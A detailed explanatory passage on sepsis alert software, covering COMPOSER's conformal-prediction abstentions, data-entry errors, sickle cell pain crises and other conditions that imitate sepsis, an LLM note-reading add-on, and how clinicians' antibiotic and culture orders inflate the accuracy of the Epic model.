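### How COMPOSER declines to answer

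COMPOSER decides when to return "indeterminate" by a method called conformal prediction, which has four steps:

1. The model condenses the patient's current data into a short list of numbers.
2. It compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it.
3. For each set, it calculates the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. This share is the p-value.
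4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less for both sets, the model returns "indeterminate". If it is higher for either set, the model calculates a risk score.

Suppose each reference set contains 1,000 examples. If 30 in the sepsis set and 20 in the other are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.02, and the patient gets no score. If 80 in the sepsis set were at least as unusual, that p-value would be 0.08 and the model would calculate a score.

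Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model on data from San Diego and Emory University Hospital, using 515,720 patients in total for training and testing. The model made hourly predictions for each patient, more than 6 million in all. It returned "indeterminate" for roughly 20% of the hours without sepsis and 8% of the hours with it. In a typical cohort, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour rejected, so most patients whom the model did not score at one hour received a score at another.

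In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The paper attributes the reduction to COMPOSER's abstentions, but COMPOSER also weighted old values differently from the simpler network, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of abstaining. The accuracy figures also seem to leave out the hours COMPOSER labelled indeterminate, since the hours in the results table total only about 4.9 million. If so, they describe its performance only on the patients it scored.

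On these figures, an indeterminate result is mildly reassuring. Its likelihood ratio is 0.08 / 0.20, or 0.4, which would lower a 12% chance of sepsis to about 5%. This ratio averages over very different cases, including patients with hardly any data and patients with a rare combination of results. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They suggest separating the cases by how much data is missing, so that the software could recommend further tests when missing data is the problem.

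Conformal prediction detects unusual data, which may or may not be wrong. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, which describes a later use of COMPOSER, mentions data entry errors among the possible reasons for a rejection. A temperature entered as 3.7°C instead of 37°C might well stand out. But many patients with sepsis have a systolic pressure around 82, so a false reading of 82 may pass the check, and only somebody at the bedside can catch it.

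### A mistaken blood pressure

Suppose two men share a room on a surgical ward. At 14:00 an assistant measures both blood pressures and enters them under the wrong names. Mr A, who had a knee operation two days ago, now has a recorded pressure of 82/48, and at 14:15 an alert appears for him.

Mr A's nurse arrives at 14:20 and finds him awake and comfortable, with a pulse of 76, 14 breaths a minute and no fever. His blood pressure is 128/76 in one arm and 126/74 in the other. The nurse asks who took the earlier reading, learns that the assistant measured both men in turn, and checks Mr B, whose pressure is 84/50. No alert has appeared for Mr B because his record contains Mr A's normal reading. Mr B needs a physician at once, because he could be in septic shock if he has an infection.

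The physician can now override Mr A's alert. The correction removes the reason for the alert, so his risk is roughly that of a patient without one, which at Michigan still meant a 5.4% chance of having sepsis at some point in the stay. The normal examination lowers the chance that he has sepsis now. The physician therefore orders no antibiotics or cultures but keeps the usual schedule of vital signs.

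Blood pressure can fall briefly in a patient who is becoming septic, so a normal second reading does not prove that the first was wrong. In this case, the nurse had two consistent readings, a well patient and an explanation for the error. Without an explanation, it is safer to assume that the low reading was real, and staff should repeat the measurement soon. They should not keep measuring until they get a reassuring value and then use only that one. If the second reading had also been low, the alert would have been right, and the check would have delayed the response by only a few minutes.

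Someone also has to correct the record, because dismissing an alert leaves the false entry in place for the next calculation and the next physician who reads the chart. When a patient has several readings within an hour, COMPOSER uses the median. If a false reading of 82 is followed by a correct reading of 128, the median is 105, so the false entry still distorts the score. A third reading of 126 would raise the median to 126, but deleting the false entry is better. The model also uses recent trends, and a jump from 82 to 128 would look like a real change in the patient.

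### Whether incomplete data justify an override

Missing data appears more likely to lower a sepsis score than to cause a false alarm, which weakens the case for overriding an alert because its score is based on guesses. In the ImmunoScore experiment, missing data lowered 76 results and raised 7. The COMPOSER paper's warning about sparse data points in the same direction. The FDA's list of risks for this type of software gives "delayed or ineffective treatment" as the harm that follows from missing or poor inputs. If an alert appears although several values are missing, the complete data might well have produced a higher score.

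A physician who withholds antibiotics because a lactate result is missing is acting as if it had come back normal. Suppose an alert leaves a patient with a 12% chance of sepsis, and nobody has measured lactate. One such patient in five would have a high lactate, which would raise the chance to 36%, and the other four would have a normal one, which would lower it to 6%. The average (0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 6%) is 12%, so the chance of sepsis remains 12% until the result arrives. These figures are illustrative, but the possible results of any test, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the probability before it.

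When a missing value could change the decision, clinicians have reason to obtain it. SepsisLab, a prototype built by Zhang and colleagues, ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of its prediction and shows how a result might change the predicted risk. Six clinicians who tried it liked the approach, but the prototype ran on old, anonymized records, so its effect on care is unknown.

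Correcting data only after an alert introduces its own bias. Staff re-measure the low blood pressure that triggered the alert, but a falsely normal reading, like Mr B's, triggers no alert and goes unchecked. If a nurse thinks a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, staff should re-measure the normal values too. When the hospital's data feed has failed, the absence of alerts is no evidence that patients are well, so staff have to screen them by hand until the feed returns.

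Some results will not arrive within the guideline's time limits for antibiotics. A pending result does not extend those limits, so the physician may have to decide on the evidence available.

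## Pain crises and other conditions that imitate sepsis

An alert can be based on correct data even when the patient doesn't have sepsis. Injury, pain and heart failure also change the pulse, breathing and blood tests, so software that relies on these measurements may not distinguish them from infection. This problem is especially difficult in sickle cell disease, because its pain crises look like sepsis in the record, but people with the disease are also unusually vulnerable to infection. Wrongly overriding an alert can therefore do more harm to them than to most patients.

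People with sickle cell disease inherit an abnormal hemoglobin that makes their red blood cells stiff and crescent-shaped. In a vaso-occlusive crisis, or pain crisis, these cells block small blood vessels and deprive the tissue of oxygen, which causes severe pain, often in the limbs, back or chest. *Sickle Cell Disease in the Emergency Department* (Bates and Turner, 2024) reports more than 200,000 visits a year to US emergency departments for the disease, and most of these patients come because of pain.

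### What a crisis does to the inputs

A limited search found no studies of sepsis alerts in patients with sickle cell disease. The best substitute is a study of infection during pain crises. *Procalcitonin as a Biomarker of Bacterial Infection in Sickle Cell Vaso-Occlusive Crisis* (Patel, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2014) compared three groups of patients at a hospital in Odisha, India. Ninety patients were in hospital with a pain crisis or acute chest syndrome, a lung complication of the disease, and had at least two SIRS signs among temperature, pulse and breathing rate. Of these, 24 had a proven or suspected bacterial infection and 66 had no evidence of one. Ten other patients were well and served as a comparison. The table gives each group's averages.

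| | Well (10) | Crisis, no bacterial infection (66) | Crisis with bacterial infection (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, per minute | 79 | 105 | 112 |
| Temperature | 37.0°C | 37.8°C | 38.5°C |
| Systolic blood pressure, mm Hg | 118 | 117 | 113 |
| White cells, per mm³ | 8,300 | 11,200 | 11,800 |
| C-reactive protein, mg/L | 8 | 110 | 119 |

Pain raises the heart rate. The uninfected patients averaged well over the SIRS limit of 90 beats per minute, and the infected patients averaged only 7 beats more. Heart rates varied by more than that within each group, so a fast pulse is a poor guide to infection. The study probably overstates the heart rate in a typical crisis, because it included only patients who met SIRS. Still, such patients made up at least 90 of the 152 whom the hospital admitted with a crisis or acute chest syndrome over two years.

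Pain also speeds up breathing. A patient whose chest hurts may take shallow breaths. According to OHSU's 2019 treatment algorithm, a flow chart for emergency staff, this can collapse parts of the lung and lead to acute chest syndrome. A fast breathing rate may therefore come from the pain or from a complication of it. Opioids slow breathing, so a normal rate after several doses of morphine offers little reassurance.

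Fever can accompany a crisis, according to StatPearls (2025), an online medical reference. In the Odisha study, infected patients had higher temperatures on average, but the two groups overlapped. White cell counts and C-reactive protein did not distinguish the groups. The white cell result is more trustworthy than the pulse result because the researchers did not use white cell counts to select patients. Some patients may also have a high count even before a crisis, since *Clinical and Laboratory Predictors of Painful Vaso-Occlusive Crisis Among Sickle Cell Disease* (Zakaria, Buhalim and colleagues, 2021) links higher counts to more frequent crises. Bates and Turner point out that other patients' blood tests do not change during a crisis, so normal results do not rule one out.

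Bilirubin is high because the body produces it when it breaks down red blood cells, and sickled cells survive only 10 to 14 days instead of about 120. *Prevalence and determinants of early markers of kidney damage* uses indirect bilirubin, one form of it, as a marker of this breakdown. A bilirubin of 2.0 mg/dL or more scores at least 2 SOFA points. These points do not count if the patient's level is always that high, but software that assumes a normal starting value would add them.

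Creatinine misleads in the opposite direction, because many young patients' kidneys filter blood unusually fast, which keeps it low. *Prevalence and associated factors of glomerular hyperfiltration among adult stable sickle cells* puts the share at 60 to 80% of children and 50 to 60% of young adults, with a decline from the age of 30 to 40. If a young woman's creatinine rises from 0.5 to 0.9 mg/dL, it has exceeded the 1.5-fold increase that usually defines acute kidney injury. Yet 0.9 looks normal and adds no SOFA points, so a "normal" creatinine is poor evidence against sepsis. A rise does not prove sepsis either. *Acute kidney injury in hospitalized children with sickle cell anemia* reports acute kidney injury in 2.5 to 17% of children hospitalized with a crisis in high-income countries, and lists dehydration and anti-inflammatory painkillers among the risk factors.

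The effect of a pain crisis on lactate is the least certain. Blocked vessels deprive tissue of oxygen, which could raise lactate, but measurements taken during pain crises seem to be lacking. A high lactate is still concerning even if the crisis caused it. Oedorf, Day and colleagues (2016), in *Serum Lactate Predicts Adverse Outcomes in Emergency Department Patients*, found that lactate predicted deterioration in patients with and without infection.

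An ordinary pain crisis can therefore produce a pulse of 105, a white cell count of 12,500 and a bilirubin of 3.0. These values meet the SIRS criteria and appear to add 2 SOFA points. A model trained on few patients with sickle cell disease could easily give such a patient a high score.

### Fever in a patient without a working spleen

The spleen helps to clear bacteria from the blood, but in sickle cell disease, repeated blockages usually destroy it during childhood. Most patients are then "functionally asplenic", meaning that the spleen no longer works, though it may still be there. This makes them particularly vulnerable to bacteria with a protective capsule, such as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. EB Medicine's *What is the current risk of bacteremia in children and young adults* puts mortality from bloodstream infection at 15 to 20% among children and young adults with the disease before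 the pneumococcal vaccine and the drug hydroxyurea were introduced. Both have changed the outlook, but OHSU still warns that adults can progress to severe sepsis very quickly.

Treating an infection is more beneficial when the patient has no spleen, so the action threshold for antibiotics is lower, perhaps 2% instead of the illustrative 5%. Infection is also common during pain crises. Among Patel and colleagues' 90 crisis patients, 27% had a bacterial infection, and six had bacteria in their blood. Not all of the infected patients had sepsis, but infection alone justifies antibiotics in a patient without a working spleen, so a physician who correctly rules out sepsis may still be wrong to withhold them.

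For a suspected crisis with a temperature above 38.5°C, the OHSU algorithm calls for a chest X-ray, blood and urine cultures, and antibiotics within 60 minutes. The first choice is ceftriaxone, with a macrolide added for suspected acute chest syndrome and vancomycin for suspected meningitis or skin infection. This is one institution's protocol from 2019, so clinicians elsewhere need to check their own hospital's current rule. In their 2024 review, Bates and Turner similarly regard any fever in a child with the disease as an emergency that calls for blood cultures, a chest X-ray and intravenous antibiotics.

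The 60-minute limit is stricter than the general guideline's three hours for possible sepsis without shock. It depends on the patient's temperature, so it still applies if a clinician overrides the alert or if no alert fires.

A temperature below the cut-off is less reassuring than clinicians might assume from the rule. The infected patients in Odisha had an average temperature of 38.5°C, which is the cut-off itself. If temperatures in both groups followed a bell curve, about half of the infected patients and 16% of the uninfected ones were above it. A temperature above 38.5°C would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3 and raise the chance of bacterial infection from 27% to 53%. A temperature at or below 38.5°C would lower it only to about 18%.

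Procalcitonin, a blood marker that rises in bacterial infection, separated the groups better. It was at least 0.5 ng/mL in all 24 infected patients and in 11 of the 66 uninfected ones. Patel and colleagues conclude that patients below 0.5 may not need antibiotics, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. None of the 55 crisis patients below 0.5 had a documented infection, but that result is compatible with a true infection rate of up to about 6%, which is above both illustrative thresholds. All 66 uninfected patients received ceftriaxone on admission, which could have cured infections that the cultures missed. In an earlier Paris study that the paper cites, two of six patients with invasive infections had levels of about 0.1. A low procalcitonin can support an override that has other good grounds, but it is a weak reason to withhold antibiotics from a patient with a high fever.

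### Acute chest syndrome

OHSU diagnoses acute chest syndrome when a chest X-ray shows a new shadow in the lung and the patient has a cough, fast breathing, fever or low oxygen. Infection, blocked vessels in the lung, or fat released from damaged bone marrow can cause it. The syndrome closely resembles pneumonia. StatPearls attributes a quarter of deaths from sickle cell disease to it.

An examination alone often misses acute chest syndrome. Bates and Turner cite a study in which routine X-rays revealed more than 60% of cases before clinicians suspected them. They also report that 10 to 20% of hospitalized patients develop the syndrome, often about two and a half days after admission for pain. So correctly overriding an alert in the emergency department does not by itself justify overriding another on the third day, even if the patient's pain is the same.

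Physicians seldom need to distinguish acute chest syndrome from bacterial pneumonia right away, because both are treated with antibiotics. The distinction matters more for fluids, and OHSU cautions against giving too much because acute chest syndrome can cause fluid to collect in the lungs. If blood pressure and lactate are normal, a physician can give the antibiotics without a large fluid bolus.

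### Two patients with the same alert

In a hypothetical example, two 25-year-olds with sickle cell disease arrive in pain. Both trigger the same alert, which gives no explanation beyond "high risk". The values below are invented, and each patient's usual values come from their clinic record.

| | Ms C | Mr D |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Back and thighs, as in earlier crises | Usual leg pain and new chest pain |
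| Temperature | 37.1°C | 38.9°C |
| Pulse | 108 | 112 |
| Breathing rate | 18 | 26 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 91% |
| Blood pressure, mm Hg | 118/72 | 116/70 |
| White cells (usual) | 12,600 (12,300) | 12,400 (12,100) |
| Bilirubin, mg/dL (usual) | 3.1 (3.0) | 2.8 (2.7) |
| Creatinine, mg/dL (usual) | 0.6 (0.6) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| Lactate, mmol/L | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Ms C meets two SIRS criteria, a pulse over 90 and a white cell count over 12,000. Her bilirubin would score 2 SOFA points if her usual value were normal. But only her pulse has changed from her usual values, and pain explains it. The physician asks her whether this pain feels like her earlier crises, then examines her chest, abdomen, skin and joints and finds no sign of infection.

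Ms C's physician can defensibly decline antibiotics, cultures and a fluid bolus. The OHSU algorithm also recommends pain relief and a blood count for a patient like her, with typical pain and no fever. The 18% chance of infection calculated above would be too high to justify withholding antibiotics, but it covers everyone at or below 38.5°C, including patients with a cough and a temperature of 38.4°C. Ms C's chance should be far lower, although no study has measured it for patients exactly like her.

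Ms C needs pain relief promptly, and it also helps the physician check whether pain caused her fast pulse. If it did, her pulse should slow as the pain eases, so the nurse repeats her vital signs an hour after the first dose. If her pulse is still 108 when she is comfortable, the physician needs to look for another cause. If she develops a fever, the 60-minute rule applies.

Mr D's blood tests are just as close to his usual values, but withholding antibiotics from him would be indefensible because he has a high fever, low oxygen and a pain he has not had before. He needs a chest X-ray, cultures, oxygen, a call to hematology, and ceftriaxone with a macrolide within the hour. He would need the antibiotics even if the X-ray were clear, because the fever alone is enough to justify them. The physician can reasonably refuse only the alert's call for a large volume of fluid.

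A third patient, with typical pain and a temperature of 38.2°C, would be harder to judge. OHSU's limit does not apply, but the patient has a fever by the SIRS definition and no working spleen. The physician could order an X-ray, cultures and procalcitonin, and recheck the temperature soon. The patient should get antibiotics if any of these raises concern or if the results are slow to arrive. Withholding antibiotics because "crises cause fevers" would be a poor override, since that reason does not distinguish this patient from one with an infection.

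### When staff do not believe the pain

Staff can reasonably conclude that Ms C has only a pain crisis, but assuming the same about Mr D would be dangerous. Staff may be quick to make that assumption. Bates and Turner report that clinicians often see patients with sickle cell disease as seeking drugs and undertreat their pain. Up to 67% of patients put off going to the emergency department, partly because of how staff have treated them before. A patient who has waited two days at home may arrive with a more advanced infection.

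Emergency departments may underrate the urgency of sickle cell crises. HealthDay's *Majority of Patients in ED With Sickle Cell Crisis Not Triaged Appropriately* (2025) reports on a study of 66 visits for uncomplicated crises. Staff assigned 43 (65%) to the less urgent of two triage levels. The study is small and concerns the speed of pain relief, so it does not show that staff also miss sepsis, but a longer wait for a nurse also delays a second temperature reading.

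Doubting the patient's pain also weakens the case for an override. No test measures pain in sickle cell disease, and StatPearls calls the patient's own report the only guide. Ms C's physician relied on her report both to explain her fast pulse and to establish that the pain was typical. A physician who thinks she is exaggerating cannot also attribute her pulse of 108 to severe pain. That leaves the pulse unexplained, so the alert deserves more attention.

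Patients are also the best source on whether a crisis differs from earlier ones. Bates and Turner advise a full work-up whenever a patient says that it feels different, because staff may otherwise settle on the familiar diagnosis too soon. Asking the patient about this is one of the reasonable checks a physician must make before an override is justified.

### Other imitators

Nguyen, Mwakalindile and colleagues (2014), in *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, reviewed 795 patients with alerts at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in early 2012. The alert required two SIRS criteria together with low blood pressure or a lactate of at least 2. Clinicians did not see it during the study. Reviewers found sepsis in 355 patients (45%), and the other 440 mostly had one of these conditions:

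- non-infectious digestive disorders (26%)
- injuries (26%)
- heart and circulatory conditions (20%)
- non-infectious lung conditions (10%)
- overdose or intoxication (10%)

The 45% is much higher than the Epic model's predictive values, but the figures may not be comparable. The reviewers defined sepsis as a serious infection plus the same signs that triggered the alert, so they only had to decide whether the patient had an infection. They also relied on emergency clinicians' notes and did not use later hospital records.

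A patient whose condition imitates sepsis may still be seriously ill. The hospital admitted 83% of the patients with false alerts, compared with 91% of those with sepsis and 6% of a sample without alerts. A physician who decides that a patient is bleeding internally and does not have sepsis has good reason to decline antibiotics, but the patient still needs urgent attention.

Surgery, trauma and pancreatitis all injure tissue, which can raise the temperature, pulse and white cell count without any infection. *Biology of sepsis* names trauma and pancreatitis as examples. After an operation, a mild fever on the first day often comes from the surgery itself, while a new fever on the fifth day should prompt a search for an infected wound or a leak.

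In *diabetic ketoacidosis*, acid builds up in the blood of a patient who lacks insulin. The patient breathes fast to clear the acid, and fluid loss speeds up the heart. A confirmed diagnosis of ketoacidosis explains these vital signs but does not rule out infection, which is a common trigger. *Steroids* can imitate infection by raising the white cell count, and they may hide it by suppressing a fever.

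Heart disease can imitate sepsis and occur alongside it. According to *Mixed Cardiogenic-Vasodilatory Shock*, up to a third of patients meet the SIRS criteria on admission to cardiac intensive care, often without a documented infection. But studies have reported sepsis in 15 to 20% or more of patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, so a failing heart is a weak reason to stop looking for an infection.

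Treatments can trigger alerts too. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) examined an alert in a children's intensive care unit at the University of Michigan. The alert gives points for vital signs outside the normal range for the child's age, and more for a large change from the child's own baseline, such as a 20% change in heart rate. Routine care such as inhaled treatments, suctioning and vibrating-vest therapy prompted 134 of 895 alerts (15%) in the winter of 2019–20 and 114 of 925 (12%) a year later. Some inhaled drugs do raise the heart rate temporarily, but at least one alert followed a false heart rate reading of 531 during vest therapy.

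If a child was comfortable before an inhaled treatment and looks well after it, the nurse can reasonably wait for the effect to wear off and count the pulse again. The nurse should not skip the second count, because children who need these treatments often have lung disease, and pneumonia may be the reason for the treatment. In this unit, a low score on the follow-up questions also silenced the alert for six hours, so the software would give no second warning during that time even if something other than the treatment was causing the fast pulse.

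### A language model that reads the notes

Most sepsis models use only numbers and coded entries, while the evidence for an imitator is often in a physician's written notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes an attempt to use those notes. The San Diego team added a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to COMPOSER for patients with uncertain scores:

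1. COMPOSER calculates a risk score from 0 to 1 every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert without any check of the notes.
2. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs such as chest pain, jaundice or a suspected bacterial infection. It answers yes or no three times for each sign, and the majority answer counts.
3. A separate calculator ranks severe sepsis against 18 imitators, including pancreatitis, heart failure and diabetic ketoacidosis.
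4. An alert follows only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes contain a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The calculator in the third step uses Bayes' rule. For each disease *D* and the signs *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on in the notes,

probability of *D* ∝ *P*(*D*) × *P*(*S*₁ | *D*) × *P*(*S*₂ | *D*) × …

It multiplies how common the disease is by how often each sign occurs in patients who have it. This treats the signs as independent, so it can double-count the evidence from related signs such as fever and a fast pulse.

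The team tested the system on emergency visits from late 2023 and then on live data from 754 visits in May and June 2024. Every patient had at least one COMPOSER score above 0.5.

| | 2023 records, COMPOSER alone | 2023 records, with notes | 2024 live data, COMPOSER alone | 2024 live data, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
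| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

At the live rates, a 20-bed department would get about one false alarm every six hours instead of two every three hours. Comparing sepsis with other diagnoses seems to matter. When the language model looked only for signs of sepsis, the predictive value on the 2023 records was 31.9%. When it was asked only to decide from the notes whether the patient had sepsis, sensitivity fell to 34.4%.

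However, the scoring rules favored the full system. The researchers counted a hit if the system listed severe sepsis among its top five diagnoses for a patient with sepsis, but counted a false alarm only if it ranked severe sepsis first for a patient without sepsis. If a patient had heart failure but not sepsis, and the system ranked sepsis third, it could trigger an alert in practice without counting as a false alarm in the study. The true predictive value is therefore probably lower than 58%. Clinicians never saw the 2024 alerts, so the trial could not show whether patients would benefit.

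Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert appeared. The abstract describes these patients as having bacterial infections, which is a stronger claim than the review supports. Even so, a physician who correctly rules out sepsis may still find an infection that needs treatment.

Pain crisis is not among the 18 imitators, so the calculator cannot give the correct alternative to sepsis for Ms C. The label could also misclassify patients like her who develop a fever. It counts infection as suspected after a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and clinicians readily order both for febrile patients with sickle cell disease. In Odisha, 11 of the 66 uninfected patients stayed on antibiotics after the third day because their fever persisted. If such a patient's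 bilirubin also rose because red blood cells were breaking down, the label could count the crisis as sepsis.

For Mr D, the danger is a missed alert. If his physician wrote "typical pain crisis, seeking opioids" and did not mention infection, the language model might find no suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes, and his COMPOSER score of 0.7 would then trigger no alert. Relying on a physician's notes in this way reduces false alarms, but the software may also fail to alert when the physician has overlooked an infection.

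## Alerts in patients who have already received antibiotics

An antibiotic order, like a physician's note, can reflect a suspicion of infection. If the order raises the patient's score, the alert may only repeat what the team already suspects. The drug may also suppress signs of infection, which makes a normal chart less reassuring. The model may also have learned from past patients who were labeled septic partly because they had received antibiotics, even if these were only preventive.

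### When the alert repeats the team's own suspicion

According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. Version 2 still uses medication records and procedures, and TREWS uses medications, procedures and consultation orders.

Suppose a physician sees a patient with a cough and fever at 09:00, puts the chance of sepsis at 30%, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Once the model registers the antibiotic, the patient's score on version 1 rises from 5 to 7 and an alert appears at 09:20, although the patient's condition has not changed. The physician's estimate should stay close to 30%, because raising it in response to the alert would count the physician's own suspicion twice.

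This physician can decline to repeat existing orders. But 30% is still far above the illustrative 5% threshold for antibiotics, so a redundant alert is no reason to cancel them. Before deciding that an alert is redundant, the physician should compare its time with the order times and check whether anything else changed in between. If the patient's blood pressure fell at 09:15, the alert may contain new information.

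Late alerts are common with version 1. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined two county emergency departments in Houston, where 2,253 visits in 2023 involved both sepsis and an alert. In half of those visits, the alert appeared after sepsis had begun. According to the paper, orders for cultures and antibiotics may have influenced the score, but clinicians could also see the alerts and may have placed some orders in response.

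### Scoring the Epic model before treatment began

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much version 1 depends on what clinicians have already done. The study used 77,582 adult hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. It counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate measurement or a blood culture as a sign that a clinician had recognized possible sepsis. Such an order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases.

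The researchers then took each patient's highest score before a given cut-off and measured how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without. An earlier cut-off excluded scores that clinicians' decisions could have made more accurate. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are for the hospital's alert threshold of 6, and a dash marks a figure that the article does not give.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
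|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a fluid order | 0.61 | – | 8% |
| Before an antibiotic or fluid order | 0.55 | – | – |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 5.9% |
| Before a lactate or blood culture order | 0.49 | – | – |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

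Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than guessing. Patients with an alert at that stage had a 5% chance of sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% for all patients, so the alert's likelihood ratio was close to 1. Of the individual orders, the blood culture made the largest difference. Kamran and colleagues suggest that clinicians order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from the earlier Michigan validation, which Kamran and colleagues say used scores from before the onset of sepsis. If so, the earlier figure still included many scores calculated after a clinician had started to investigate.

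Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because the model had less data. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two causes, the researchers built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the Epic model lost the same 0.09 through lack of data, its use of clinicians' orders would explain roughly the other 0.06.

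An AUROC below 0.5 would normally mean that patients with sepsis tended to score lower than those without it. Here it may partly reflect that patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, so the highest score for many of them could have been taken from several days of scores. The result also comes from one hospital.

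Two later studies repeated the test on version 2 and found much better results. The four-system study moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For septic patients whom the model flagged in time, the last column gives the median warning time before that order, or before sepsis if there was no order.

| Site | AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Median warning |
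|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| OHSU | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

Version 1 again lost much of its accuracy under the same test. The study could count as septic only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it missed any septic patients who were never treated. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders used to define sepsis cases. The researchers consider this a limited problem because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and the hospitals had already been using version 1.

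Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognized sepsis at Mass General Brigham, where clinicians could not see the scores. But in one comparison, under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. A second measure, which is higher when more of the patients with high scores have sepsis, improved from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure depends on how common sepsis is, so the two analyses may have included different mixes of patients.

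A clinician using version 1 can reasonably assume that an alert shortly after the first orders adds little. That assumption is riskier with version 2, which often gives some warning before anyone has acted. All four systems had adjusted version 2 to their own patients, so a hospital that has not done this can't rely on their figures.

### Negative cultures and normal signs after the first dose

The best evidence on how antibiotics hide infection comes from blood cultures, which detect bacteria by growing them. *Blood Culture Results Before and After Antimicrobial Administration* (FABLED Investigators, 2019) reports on the 325 emergency patients mentioned earlier. Staff at seven North American hospitals drew cultures from each patient before antibiotics and again within two hours of starting them. Each patient served as their own comparison, so differences in illness between patients cannot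 explain the result.

The share of patients with a positive blood culture fell from 31.4% before the first dose of antibiotics to 19.4% within two hours after it. Of the 102 patients whose first culture was positive, only 54 (52.9%) had a positive second one. When staff also used cultures from other sites, they found an organism in 67.6% of these patients.

Other studies point the same way, although their patients differed:

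- *Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit* reports a study of 599 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock. Cultures were positive in 50.6% of patients sampled before antibiotics and 27.7% of those sampled afterwards. Among 35 patients sampled at both times, the number with positive cultures fell from 20 to 9.
- *PCR-based Sepsis@Quick test is superior in comparison with blood culture* found positive cultures in 42.9% of patients without earlier antibiotics and 27.2% of those with them. A test for bacterial DNA showed no such drop, probably because it does not need living bacteria.

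A negative culture is weak evidence against sepsis even when it is drawn before treatment. Suppose the chance of sepsis is 50%, cultures detect cases at the two rates above, and they are never positive without sepsis. A negative culture then lowers the chance to 41% if drawn before treatment and to only 45% if drawn after. If some of the 325 patients did not actually have sepsis, the true detection rates are higher and a negative culture is somewhat more informative.

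A negative culture can also be correct. *The Role of Mid-Regional Proadrenomedullin in the Differential Diagnosis* lists conditions that imitate sepsis among the explanations for negative cultures, along with viruses, fungi and bacteria that are difficult to grow. A physician who overrides an alert because the cultures are negative should therefore know when staff drew them and have a further reason to suspect another diagnosis.

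Successful treatment also brings down a fever and a high white cell count, though none of these studies measured how quickly. A patient who received antibiotics at a clinic in the morning may arrive at the hospital with a temperature of 37.4°C and a white cell count of 10,500. These values are weaker evidence against infection than they would have been before treatment. Paracetamol can also lower the temperature, whatever caused the fever. The physician needs to know what the patient took before arriving, including drugs that the hospital's record does not show.

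Software that relies on these measurements has the same problem. If treatment has brought the temperature and pulse back to normal, the score may fall even though an abscess remains. A low score after several doses is therefore a poor reason to stop antibiotics.

### How preventive antibiotics can count as sepsis

A model's label can be wrong even when every entry in the record is correct. The four-system study identified sepsis from two events:

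1. *Suspected infection.* A clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics. The first dose had to fall between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.
2. *Organ dysfunction.* The patient's SOFA score changed by at least 2 points from its starting value, between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

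A patient might receive three preventive doses of antibiotics around a bowel operation. The next day, a physician orders a urine culture because of a mild fever, and the result is negative. The patient's platelet count also drops after blood loss, which adds 2 SOFA points. The record now meets both conditions, although the patient never had an infection. A single preventive dose would not have been enough, because the rule requires two doses.

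A model trained on these mislabeled patients may learn to treat recovery from surgery as sepsis, and a test that uses the same label will count the resulting false alerts as correct. The opposite error occurs when a patient has sepsis but nobody orders cultures or antibiotics. The label then marks the patient as free of sepsis, and a correct alert counts as false.

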